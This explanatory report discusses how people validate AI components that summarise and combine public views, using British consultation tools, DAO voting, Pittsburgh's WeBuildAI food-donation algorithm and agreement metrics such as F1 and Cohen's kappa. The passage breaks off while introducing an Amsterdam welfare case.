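# Human validation of the democratic components of AI decision systems

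## What is a democratic component, and what does it mean for people to validate it?

Governments, companies, associations and citizens' assemblies often ask many people for their views before they settle a question, and some now use AI systems for part of that work. A democratic component is any part of an AI system that collects, summarises, predicts or combines people's views, or drafts statements a group might accept, to help reach a collective decision. It might, for example, predict how people would vote or add up their preferences. In human validation, people test such a component before release or after a change to find out whether it does what it should for the people whose views it represents.

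British public consultations are the best-documented case. The government runs around 600 of them a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator is a government team, and Consult is its tool for analysing consultation responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) evaluates a second tool, built with the Alan Turing Institute. Both tools use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Ministers will not read 100,000 responses themselves, so they rely on an account of them, and these tools produce much of that account.

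### One consultation, from response to decision

A ministry might ask the public whether to restrict the advertising of unhealthy food. An official record of *Consult*, a tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), uses such a consultation as its example. Possible themes include "freedom of choice", "descriptive food labelling" and "making healthy food cheaper".

The first component, collection, turns whatever people type into a table with one answer for each person and question. The damaging errors concern who is in the table. People who could not use the form are missing, and an organised campaign can fill thousands of rows. When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, it analysed the answers from a campaign website separately. A hostile respondent can also type instructions to the LLM instead of an opinion, which is called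 prompt injection. The Department for Transport lists this among the risks it is still working on.

The next component, theme generation, takes all the answers to one question and produces a list of themes. In the Consultation Analysis Tool, an LLM makes several passes over the answers in shuffled batches, proposing themes on each pass, and a further step merges duplicates. Officials then edit the list. The most serious error is leaving out a theme. If "making healthy food cheaper" is missing from the edited list, no later step can count it, and the final charts will look complete without it. Themes can also be too broad. A theme called "cost" would group people who fear higher grocery prices with people who want subsidised vegetables, and the minister would learn only that many respondents mentioned money.

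Theme mapping takes in one answer and the approved list of themes, and outputs the themes that the answer contains. A few scattered mistakes do little harm, because policy teams mostly look at which themes are common. The Incubator for AI would worry if the top theme slipped to third place, but much less if a count came out at 280 instead of 300. Mistakes in the same direction are worse, because enough of them would change the order of the themes. Researchers who checked the Consultation Analysis Tool found cases where it had "read too much between the lines", and others where it got the sentiment of a response wrong. Filing a sarcastic remark about freedom of choice as support for it would be an error of the second kind.

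Officials write the final consultation report when they use either British tool, but some systems for deliberation draft text themselves. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) lists consensus statements among the things LLMs now produce for citizens' assemblies. Generative social choice, a line of research, also studies how to draft statements that represent a group. A drafting component takes in opinions or themes and produces a text for people to endorse or reject. It can fail by producing a text that people accept only because it avoids what they disagree about. For example, "Advertising rules should protect children and respect choice" would offend almost nobody, but it leaves out the entire dispute about a ban. Ohren and colleagues warn that a contested discussion can become a tidy output that omits the dissent.

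A further component may combine preferences. It takes in votes or ratings, real or predicted, and puts out a score or a ranking. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, set out one such rule. Participants weight a fixed set of criteria and rate from 0 to 100 how well each option meets each criterion; the component averages weights and ratings over all participants and computes

score of an option = sum over the criteria of (average weight × average rating).

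They also suggest discounting ratings that fall far from the group's average, to guard against manipulation. Suppose ten people rate an advertising ban for its effect on small shops. Nine give it 80, and the only shopkeeper gives it 5, so the average is 72.5. A rule that drops ratings more than two standard deviations from the mean removes the shopkeeper's rating and raises the average to 80. Because the rule considers only distance from the mean, it excludes the shopkeeper's informed rating just as it would a manipulator's.

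Finally, an official or an assembly reads the charts, ranking or draft and makes a decision. The most likely error at this stage is misinterpreting them. People choose whether to answer a consultation, so the share of responses expressing a view does not show how common that view is among the public. Internal guidance at the Department for Transport therefore recommends writing "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt".

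### Reviewing an output and validating a component

People already take part at several points in this chain, often by checking or approving individual results while the system is in use. This is output review, which is easily mistaken for validation.

The QOC DAO proposal shows the difference. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members run a shared project or fund by online vote, typically with blockchain tokens. QOC stands for question, option and criteria. Jansen and Verdot want to bring AI into such votes in steps. At first, the members rate each proposal themselves. Then AI agents take over the rating. The system identifies the groups a proposal affects, sets up one or more agents to represent each group, and combines the agents' scores into a recommendation, which the members use to approve or reject the proposal. In the last step, the members no longer vote,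 and the agents' result is the decision.

The approve-or-reject vote is output review. It can stop a bad recommendation, but it covers one proposal at a time and doesn't test whether an agent that represents affected users, for example, rates proposals as those users would. Members could approve fifty sound recommendations in a row even if that agent was wrong every time, because the other agents outweighed it. To validate the agent, the organisation would have to recruit affected users, have them rate a sample of proposals before seeing the agent's scores, and compare the two sets of ratings on each criterion. That evidence matters most in the last step, where there is no longer a vote that could catch a mistake.

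Ohren and colleagues make a related complaint about "human-in-the-loop" designs, in which an operator supervises an automated process. They object that one person ends up representing all of society and usually lacks the power to challenge the system's built-in assumptions.

The same action can be output review or validation, depending on its purpose. In the Incubator for AI's test, reviewers looked at answers with Consult's themes already ticked and corrected the ticks, as they would in output review. This was validation because they did it on a sample, so that the Department for Work and Pensions could decide whether to use Consult on the full set of responses. A policy team that signs off the list of themes for its own consultation is reviewing an output, but anyone who later counts the team's corrections can use them as evidence about the component.

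Engineers draw a further line, between verification and validation. Verification asks whether a component meets its specification: whether it processes every response, for instance, and assigns only themes from the approved list. Developers can check that without consulting a single citizen. For validation, the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards agency, borrows a definition from the ISO 9000 quality standard: objective evidence that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". A component can pass the first test and fail the second. If the specification asks for the ten most frequent themes, a component that returns precisely those is correct, and a rare objection that should have changed the policy is still missing. (The Consultation Analysis Tool looks for rare but relevant themes separately, under the name "golden insights".)

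The words "specific intended use" also limit how far a result generalizes. Good performance on a transport consultation is weak evidence of good performance on one about disability benefits, and the Incubator for AI cites the need to test across topics as a reason for repeating its evaluations. The ISO definition doesn't specify whose requirements count. In a consultation, the ministry that commissions the tool and the people who wrote the responses may well disagree about this.

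### How testers put a number on agreement

Most tests compare the component's output with human judgements of the same material, known as reference data. The human judges either answer without seeing the component's output, in a blind evaluation, or see it first and correct it, in a non-blind evaluation. Non-blind evaluation is closer to real use, but seeing the output first can anchor the judges, drawing their answers towards it. Scores from the two designs are not interchangeable. The Department for Transport reports scores for its tool's theme mapping of 0.75 in a blind evaluation and 0.93 in a non-blind one, though on different questions.

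Those figures are F1 scores, which combine two simpler measures. Precision is the share of the component's labels that the reviewer also gave. Recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the component found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose the component assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Both of the component's themes match the reviewer's, so precision is 1. The component found two of the reviewer's three themes, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × 1 × 2/3 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 0.8. If the component had assigned C and the reviewer had not, precision and recall would swap and F1 would still be 0.8. Because of this symmetry, F1 can also compare two reviewers without treating either as the authority. The Incubator for AI calculates F1 both between the component and a reviewer and between two reviewers, and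 concedes that the reviewer's label is not necessarily the correct one.

It then averages F1 over all responses, so a long response with many themes counts no more than a short one. F1 is undefined for responses in which neither side finds a theme. The Incubator leaves these out, while the Department for Transport scores them as 1. This choice changed the overall result by at most one percentage point in the department's data, but it could have a large effect on a question where half the respondents write "no comment".

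Testing theme generation takes an extra step because testers must compare two lists of themes that are worded differently. Someone must decide whether "making healthy food cheaper" and "subsidise fruit and vegetables" are the same theme, and comparing a list of 12 themes with a list of 10 means judging 120 pairs. The department used an LLM judge for this, which is a language model that scores another system's output in place of a person. An LLM judge can be wrong, so testers have to check its judgments against human ones.

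The other family of measures comes from social research, where it serves to measure inter-rater reliability, the agreement between two people who label the same material. Raw agreement is the share of all decisions, theme present or theme absent, on which they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two people would reach if each handed out labels at random, at their usual rate. The correction has an awkward property, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) discusses as a paradox: kappa can be low when agreement is high. Here are two invented cases, each with 100 responses and a single theme.

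| | Common theme | Rare theme |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers mark the theme | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first reader marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second reader marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither marks it | 45 | 85 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| F1 for this theme | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the rare theme, each reader marks 10 responses in 100. By chance alone they would agree on 82%, nearly always because both left the box empty. They actually agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 points possible above chance. A university teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, suggests balancing positive and negative cases when planning a study, but consultation responses are not balanced in this way. When there are a dozen themes and answers are about thirty words long, most themes are absent from most answers. On one such question in the Department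 for Transport's test data, human annotators agreed on 91% of labels but had a kappa of 0.34 (in a version of the measure for three people).

The last row of the table, which excludes the empty boxes, also falls, which is a reason not to dismiss the low figure as a statistical quirk. The first reader found the rare theme in ten answers, and the second reader confirmed it in only five of them. Agreement about the other 85 answers doesn't help the people who wrote those ten. Verbal grades for kappa don't help much either, because the department cites two scales, and a value of 0.7 is "substantial" agreement on one and "moderate" on the other.

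Kappa also changes the reading of the QOC DAO proposal's own test. Jansen and Verdot ran three OpenAI models on 102 past votes of one organisation, PowerDAO, and compared the results with the members' decisions. The models matched the members in about 67%, 55% and 52% of cases. But the members had approved 70 of the 102 proposals, so approving everything would have matched them 69% of the time, more often than any of the models did. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is nearly the same for all three models, between 0.17 and 0.18, despite their different match rates. On this evidence, none of them is close to being able to replace the members.

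### A practice without a name

This kind of testing has no single name or standard, and work on it is spread across at least three literatures that seldom cite one another. Government evaluators write about performance and inter-rater reliability. Deliberation researchers write about oversight, and Ohren and colleagues propose "democracy-in-the-loop", in which participants can contest and readjust an AI system while they use it. Participatory designers write about co-creation. In that third literature, *Human-Centered AI for Democracy* (Mariani, Sacco and colleagues, 2026) describes research split into disciplinary silos, where citizens are rarely involved in designing, testing or evaluating AI tools for public deliberation and few robust frameworks exist for involving them.

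Standards bodies are working on AI testing in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives an overview for test engineers and auditors. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* began as an outline, and NIST asked reviewers whether even its general direction should change. People also use "human in the loop" to mean different things. The Incubator for AI uses it both for officials who sign off a list of themes and for the reviewers who tested Consult's mapping, while in deliberation research it means a lone operator with little power over the system.

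## Why ask stakeholders instead of relying on the developers' own tests?

Developers can test much of a consultation tool without asking anyone outside their team. Recruiting members of the public takes longer and costs more, so it needs a justification. Writers on AI and democracy offer four, some of which justify less than they first appear to.

### The case for asking people

Developers have no list of right answers for what 15,000 people meant, and even the accuracy scores they publish depend on labels from human readers. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that the people who wrote the responses should be among those readers. Someone might spend an hour writing about how their city should use its budget, then find that the summary omits their view or reports a consensus they never joined. Weinberg wants organisers to return AI-written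 summaries to participants for correction before decision-makers see them.

Any careful reader can tell whether a response mentions bus fares, but the person who wrote it is the better judge of what an ironic or badly worded remark meant. It therefore makes sense to ask people whether the tool understood their responses. They can't tell from one response how much weight it deserves among thousands, though, and they may want more than a fair share. People who can see the whole set should judge whether the tool treated everyone fairly.

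Another argument for asking stakeholders is that technical settings contain political choices. Suppose 1,000 people comment on a new road charge. 300 welcome cleaner air, 240 worry about low-paid drivers, 210 worry about small firms, and nobody raises more than one of these points. If the tool keeps these as three separate themes, clean air comes first. If it merges the two worries into "cost", cost comes first with 450. The tool could label every response correctly under either set of themes, so accuracy scores cannot show which to use, but a minister would take a different message from each. Weinberg objects that private firms now make such choices, including which voices to surface and what counts as relevant, without a democratic mandate.

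A ministry could answer that its officials edit the list of themes and work for a minister who answers to Parliament. That is a fair answer when officials know they are making the choice, but a weaker one when a developer has already made it in a prompt they never read. Ministries also have a stake in the result. In interviews for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), some transport organisations blamed late consultation reports on "political interpretation", especially where the responses challenged what the department wanted to do. A panel of respondents could show officials that the breadth of the "cost" theme changes the result, and for whom. It would not settle how broad the theme should be, since drivers and shopkeepers may want different lists.

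A tool can also have high average accuracy while failing a small group. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. If a tool handles 95% of the other 9,800 correctly and gets all 200 wrong, its overall accuracy is still 93.1%. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites several studies in which minority viewpoints were under-represented in LLM summaries or in the text that models learn from. Minority views can also be disadvantaged after a summary includes them. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) reviews a British trial of the Habermas Machine, an LLM from Google DeepMind that drafts group statements. Its revised statements mentioned dissenting views, but support still grew more for majority positions than for minority ones.

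Developers could fix much of this themselves by reporting results for each theme and each group of respondents. Weinberg proposes a similar rule, under which independent testers would check that a tool preserves rare and dissenting contributions about as often as human analysts do, and a tool that failed could not be used. Comparing tools with human analysts is sensible because humans miss things too. But developers can't report on a group they haven't thought of. In another of Weinberg's examples, Spanish-language responses about undocumented residents' access to care are lost in a theme called "access and affordability". A tester who didn't know about that concern would probably accept the theme. This supports asking stakeholders what to test for more than it supports having them run the tests.

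The last argument is about rights. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects third parties, when they cannot reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A road charge easily meets the first two conditions. Gilman, in *Democratizing AI*, calls public participation a democratic right. Her example is a Brooklyn landlord who planned in 2019 to replace his tenants' keys with facial recognition, then dropped the plan after they protested and filed a formal complaint. Gilman thinks the dispute might never have led to a protest and complaint if he had asked the tenants first.

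People with a claim to influence a decision have the strongest case for checking a software component behind it when that component could change the outcome without anyone noticing. The claim doesn't obviously extend to all the software involved. Drivers, for example, don't expect to inspect a ministry's spreadsheets. People can also check through representatives, as voters do through election observers. There is some evidence that they care about being able to check. In the experiment behind *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants judged a decision partly by whether they could see how it was produced. Those who had no way to express themselves and couldn't see a vote count described the process as hollow, and one wanted to know how the developers had programmed the AI.

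### Objections

People's approval of a component doesn't make the process legitimate. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer validation to challenge, and agreement to productive disagreement. A tool can also make people feel better about a process that has not changed. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a trial of VoicesView, which summarises public comments from council meetings and cites the originals. Among 72 participants in Ann Arbor and Seattle, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46% after they used it. Their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. Approval may also depend on the outcome. One participant in *AI and Collective Decisions* trusted the process when a proposal passed and questioned it when one failed.

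Validation is still useful despite this objection if testers claim less for it. If a panel finds that a summary has dropped a third of the objections, that finding is useful whether or not the panel has any authority. To get findings like that, testers have to ask people to look for errors or to label responses themselves, because satisfaction scores aren't enough. A good result then removes only one of the reasons to distrust the decision.

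The complaint that consultation can be a show is harder to answer. Gilman warns that policymakers use participation as "window dressing" for policies they already prefer. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) describes the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, in which 150 citizens chosen by lot wrote 149 proposals. The president had promised to pass them on "without a filter", but the government's 2021 law weakened several of the most important. A ministry could treat a validation panel the same way, publishing a favourable result and shelving a bad one. This would be harder if the ministry had announced before the test which results would delay the release. Gilman similarly advises organisers to say at the outset which decisions the public can change, and to involve people before those decisions are made.

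Some critics doubt that lay people know enough. Drawing on Klein's book *Le goût du vrai*, Ter-Minassian presents their argument that science establishes truth through evidence and method, not by consensus, and that giving every opinion equal weight ignores differences in expertise. AI also develops faster than citizens can deliberate. These are good reasons not to put software security to a vote, but they have little bearing on what a respondent meant. Gilman argues that people needn't know how to build an algorithm to judge what it should do in their lives, and recommends giving them technical advisers. This carries a risk, since some members of the French convention felt that the experts were steering them.

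None of the participants in the Department for Transport's 2023 workshops claimed, in a questionnaire beforehand, to understand AI very well. They still predicted that it would have trouble with sarcasm, slang, spelling mistakes and responses that make several points, and that civil servants might become complacent about checking its work. Some suggested running the AI alongside human analysts on the same data. The department says this research shaped the design and evaluation of its Consultation Analysis Tool. The evaluation compared the tool with human analysts and found responses whose sentiment the tool had misread.

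### What developers can settle alone

The remaining objection is partly right, because developers and other specialists test several properties of the software better without the public. They can compare totals, averages and rankings with known answers, and check that every response went in and came out exactly once. Security specialists can test the software's defences against prompt injection. A citizens' panel would be slow at all of this and would miss errors.

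Developers can mostly test reproducibility themselves. An LLM can give different output for the same input, and developers can measure how much it varies by running it repeatedly. But someone who uses the results has to say how much variation matters, as the Incubator for AI did when it prioritized the order of the top themes over exact counts. Similarly, developers can check the arithmetic of a rule for discarding outlying ratings, but their tests can't show whether the group should have such a rule.

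Developers can run the tests and calculate the results, but they can't supply the human judgements the tests depend on. Whether a theme applies to a response can only be tested against human labels. Trained readers can supply most of these labels, and respondents can help where their meaning is unclear. People with a stake in the answers need to decide how broad the themes should be, which rare concerns must be kept, and whether a drafted statement represents a group's views.

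### The Democracy Levels framework

The Democracy Levels framework by Ovadya and colleagues can be used to describe how much power such a panel has. Modelled partly on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars, it ranks decisions by how much power a company, government or other authority has transferred to a democratic process. It was designed for decisions about AI itself, such as how persuasive a chatbot may be. The examples in the right-hand column below apply it to a panel that tests a consultation tool.

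| Level | What the democratic process does | A panel testing a consultation tool |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing; the authority decides alone | There is no panel |
| L1 | Informs the authority, which interprets the advice as it likes | The ministry reads the findings and decides on release |
| L2 | Produces a complete decision, which stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it in a way fixed beforehand | A failed test stops the release unless the ministry overrides it on published grounds |
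| L3 | Makes a binding decision, if it is feasible | A failed test stops the release |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds | A new model triggers a new test |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes, under checks and balances | An independent system decides what panels test, and when |

A high level does not guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, though Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The AI company Anthropic consulted a roughly representative group of Americans on principles for a model, but Ovadya and colleagues tentatively place this consultation at L1 because Anthropic had not fixed in advance how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the principles. Merging similar principles is much like merging themes.

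The framework therefore has separate criteria for quality, under three headings. Process quality includes whether the participants are representative and well informed, whether the process resists manipulation, and whether outsiders can follow it. Delegation covers whether the authority can commit to the result and act on it. Trust includes whether the public knows of the process and accepts it, and whether watchdogs can hold the authority to its promises. The framework also includes a "Democratic System Card", which lists questions under each heading and ends with a judgement of how much power the process can safely hold.

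Most of the card's questions about process quality apply directly to AI components. For a consultation tool, they would cover whether it loses some groups' views, whether an organised campaign could distort the themes, and whether an outsider could trace a chart back to the responses. The answers matter more at higher levels. A British consultation is at L1 because ministers can weigh the summary against other evidence and disregard it. If a drafting component wrote a rule that took effect without a veto, the rule would not reflect any objection the component had missed. The card has no pass marks, though, and Ovadya and colleagues say that AI-assisted democratic processes still need their own metrics.

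### What the public thinks

The Department for Transport did its research in 2023, before it began building its tool. A consultancy, Thinks Insight & Strategy, held three-hour workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 people. It also interviewed ten citizens who had recently contacted government or answered a consultation, and nine senior people from transport organisations. By the end, most of the public participants were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, but less comfortable with it drafting replies to letters. They wanted officials to check the work, write the final report and take responsibility for it, and they saw no benefit in speed without accuracy. The organisations were comfortable too, but they wanted a human to consider their submissions properly and worried that AI might ignore an important point made by only one respondent.

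Workshops like these show why people hold a view, but they don't measure how many people hold it. Most participants had little or no experience of consultations, and they heard the department's proposed safeguards before giving their final opinions. The innovation charity Nesta found a similar pattern when it asked people about Consult, the Incubator for AI's tool. Most were comfortable with it because it handles a small part of the process, has human oversight and makes no decisions.

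Surveys about AI in general get a less favourable response than Consult did. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports a poll for Nesta of more than 2,000 British adults, in which 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly and 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there. The question probably explains part of the difference, since a particular tool with named safeguards is easier to accept than AI in general.

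The most detailed evidence on deliberation is from Germany, where Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 adults from an online panel in February 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an organised discussion, chosen at random from twelve. To isolate the effect of the label, respondents were told that AI did three of these tasks, also chosen at random, and that humans did the other three. On a scale from 1 to 7, interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when the task was attributed to AI (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34), and the rated quality of the discussion was 0.29 points lower.

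The drop in interest is small compared with the differences between respondents, whose answers had a standard deviation of about two points. But in an exploratory comparison of the tasks, people disliked the use of AI to summarise contributions, structure arguments and aggregate opinions, which is what democratic components do. They minded AI fact-checking much less. The drop was small or absent among people who saw benefits in AI and few risks, and larger among sceptics. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

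These respondents were reacting to descriptions, whereas participants in the Habermas Machine trial, which included 5,734 British residents, read actual statements and preferred the AI's to those of human mediators. Both results can be true, because people decide whether to join before they have seen what the tool produces. Better explanations may not persuade them to join, either. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, describes an experiment in which more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again.

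If an organiser recruits a panel by advertising for volunteers to test an AI tool, the people most suspicious of the tool may be the least likely to apply. The panel could then approve a component that many of the people it represents would reject.

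## Who sits on a panel, and what can each group judge?

An organiser can ask five groups to test a consultation tool: the participants whose words it processed, a new sample of the public, communities that the decision affects, policy and subject experts, and professional social researchers and facilitators who work with public opinion. These groups know different things, and how the organiser recruits them biases each group differently.

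### Five kinds of panel member

Suppose a city has consulted residents on a road charge and used an AI tool to summarise their answers. The people who responded are the best judges of what they meant, but they have seen only their own answers, so they can't judge whether the summary gives everyone's answers fair weight. They also volunteered to respond, and those who check the summary will have volunteered again, so the organiser will hear mostly from people with strong views or plenty of time. Choosing respondents at random and following up with those who don't reply reduces this bias, but it still leaves out residents who never responded to the consultation.

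Freshly sampled residents have no response of their own to defend. They can say whether they would accept a draft statement, or whether a summary would mislead an ordinary reader. If the sample is random, their answers also support an estimate for the whole city, which none of the other groups can provide. But they are poor judges of what someone else's sarcasm meant, and few will notice when a worry they have never had is missing. Organisers often buy samples from companies that keep lists of people willing to answer online surveys for money. Quotas can match these samples to the census by age and region, but the people in them are still comfortable online and used to filling in forms, and some rush.

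Shopkeepers and night-shift workers know how the charge would affect them. They can say which concerns a summary must keep, and they may recognise when a theme hides one. They can't say how common their concerns are. Organisers usually reach them through charities, unions and trade associations, whose staff may hold different views from the members.

Sometimes the intermediaries replace the community. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines official documents about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which an American county introduced in 2016 to score families for risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county collected feedback from "key external stakeholders", but the stakeholders it listed were its own staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents do not mention the concerns that researchers recorded with affected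 families in 2019, even as points that the county considered and rejected.

Policy officials and subject experts can judge whether a summary is good enough to base a decision on. An official may know, for example, that a remark about disabled drivers raises a legal question the minister has to answer, even if few people mention it. Officials can't judge whether residents would accept a draft, and they have a stake in the test because they may have written the policy and the tool would save them work.

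It is hard to find panellists who know a system well but have no stake in it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a municipal system called Avola, the staff knew the system best. But one of them, the product owner, had commissioned it, managed its development and supplied the information that colleagues published about it. The researchers also recruited ombudsmen and civil society organisations, who protect citizens from administrative harm.

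Social researchers are well suited to producing reference data because they are trained to apply a list of themes consistently. Facilitators, who run the discussions in a citizens' assembly, can say whether a draft reflects what people said in the room, including objections that nobody wrote down. Neither group can decide for the public which objections matter. Two researchers with the same training may agree on a reading that the respondent would reject. A facilitator who checks the summary of her own session is partly assessing her own work, and a researcher may have reason to dislike a tool that does part of her job.

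*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of work for red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Specialists would look for deep-seated vulnerabilities, and members of the public would look for failures that specialists may not anticipate, such as those that appear only in another language or culture. The paper also suggests combining the two.

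### Recruitment, pay and briefing

Organisers usually counter self-selection by recruiting by lot, in two steps. They first invite a large random set of residents and ask those who accept for their age, sex, education and neighbourhood. They then draw the panel at random from those who accepted, using quotas so that it matches the city on these traits. If 30% of adults have a degree, a panel of 20 has six places for graduates, however many graduates accepted.

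Quotas balance only the characteristics that the organiser includes. If 40% of residents distrust AI and accept invitations half as often as everyone else, they will make up only 25% of those who accept. A panel that matches the census can therefore still have too few sceptics. The organiser could ask about attitudes to AI on the acceptance form and set a quota for them, using a survey of the general population as the target. This helps only if the sceptics who accept resemble those who decline.

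Unpaid panels favour people with free time. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, lists compensation, transport and childcare among the ways to make participation fair, and suggests choosing places and formats that suit people who are hard to reach. Panellists should be paid for their time, whatever verdict they reach.

Panel members also need to understand what they are judging. Participants in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* went through three stages of learning about the system and the methods before the main task. In a blind evaluation, the briefing can't include the tool's output, but members can practise on responses from an old consultation. Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, so it makes sense to have a critic of the tool write part of it.

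Panel members should also know what their work is for. IEAI (2025), a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, concluded from a participation project in Amsterdam that organisers need clear and transparent objectives to keep participants' expectations realistic. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible outcomes may cause "participation fatigue", which is a particular concern for organisers who hope to reconvene the same panel after every update.

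### From comment to veto

The Turing workbook also has a scale for deciding how much power to give people, and the British government's *Stakeholder engagement process activity booklet* uses the same one. At the lowest level, a project team informs people of its decisions. At higher levels, it consults them on questions it has already chosen, partners with them to choose the questions and make decisions, or empowers them to set the agenda and decide.

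In a test of the road-charge tool, residents at the "inform" level would read about the results in a newsletter. If the city consulted them, they could comment on the list of themes. As partners, they would help choose which errors the test looks for. Empowered residents could set the pass mark and block the tool's release.

The level of involvement depends on the application's risk and on what the project team lacks. An application that doesn't directly affect people's lives or process sensitive data may need less involvement than a high-stakes one. A team needs more outside help if none of its members share the background of the people who could be badly affected. The workbook gives the example of a local authority that wants to use AI to plan public transport routes and timetables. The workbook treats this as a medium to high risk and proposes focus groups of residents as partners, or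 a citizens' jury with the power to draft a roadmap for the system. Such a jury has 12 to 24 members and deliberates for two to seven days.

The scheme's weak point is that the project team rates its own project's risk. A team could honestly rate a consultation tool as low-risk because it only summarises text and officials make the decision. But the same tool might summarise comments on library opening hours one month and on disability benefits the next, and a missing theme would do far more damage in the second. Rating each consultation would be safer than rating the tool once. The workbook does ask teams to record the reasons for their choices.

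A general veto is hard to justify for a panel of volunteers, who may simply dislike AI. It is easier to defend a narrow veto, such as letting disabled respondents block a release if the summary leaves out a concern they named beforehand.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, had stakeholders build an allocation algorithm rather than only comment on one. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Employees chose who received each donation, often for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients. Somebody had to decide how it should balance need against distance, since the neediest recipients were not always close to the donors.

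The nonprofit emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted people in the order they replied, while also aiming for variety. The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, included three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The researchers paid them $10 an hour. Fifteen completed all the individual sessions, which were spread over a year. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a demographic survey had at least a bachelor's degree.

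The clients who ate the food took no part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally didn't know how donations reached them and that the nonprofit had no contact details for them. The same substitution happened in Allegheny County, but here the researchers acknowledged it and planned to include clients in the next version.

Participants first chose between pairs of invented recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, time since the last donation and several other factors. After 40 to 50 choices, software estimated how much weight each person gave to each factor and scored recipients by a weighted sum, as in the QOC DAO proposal.

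Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand. The researchers then tested how often the learned model and the handwritten rule predicted each participant's choices on 50 new pairs. For the 14 people with published results, the learned model was right 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rule 78%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%.

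The 15 participants who finished then saw where their learned model and handwritten rule disagreed, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model. One man from a recipient organisation chose his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. If the researchers had looked only at accuracy, they would have given him a model he didn't want.

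The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. One employee favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations.

The researchers combined the 23 models using the Borda rule. For each donation, every model ranks the available recipients. If there are m recipients, the one in position k gets m − k points, and the recipient with the most points across all models comes first. Participants also discussed how much weight each group should get, and their answers averaged 46% for the nonprofit's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Because three employees shared 46% and six donors shared 11%, each employee had more than eight times the influence of a donor. Nearly all participants, including the donors, gave donors the lowest weight or tied them for lowest.

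*WeBuildAI* then reports a simulation on 1,760 past donations:

| | Employees' actual choices | Stakeholders' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm did better on every measure, but the simulation can't show how much of this was due to the stakeholders, because the researchers compared it only with employees' decisions and random allocation, not with an algorithm that developers had designed alone. They had also not yet used it on live donations.

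Participants said that taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, and most came to trust the nonprofit more. One volunteer trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and food access. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the volunteers' models that several did not.

### Welfare applications in Amsterdam

In a later case from Amsterdam, stakeholders objected to the whole project. Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) was an algorithm for selecting which welfare applications the city should investigate. It didn't process opinions, so it was not a democratic component, but the city consulted the people it would affect and ran its own tests. An employee would check each result, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

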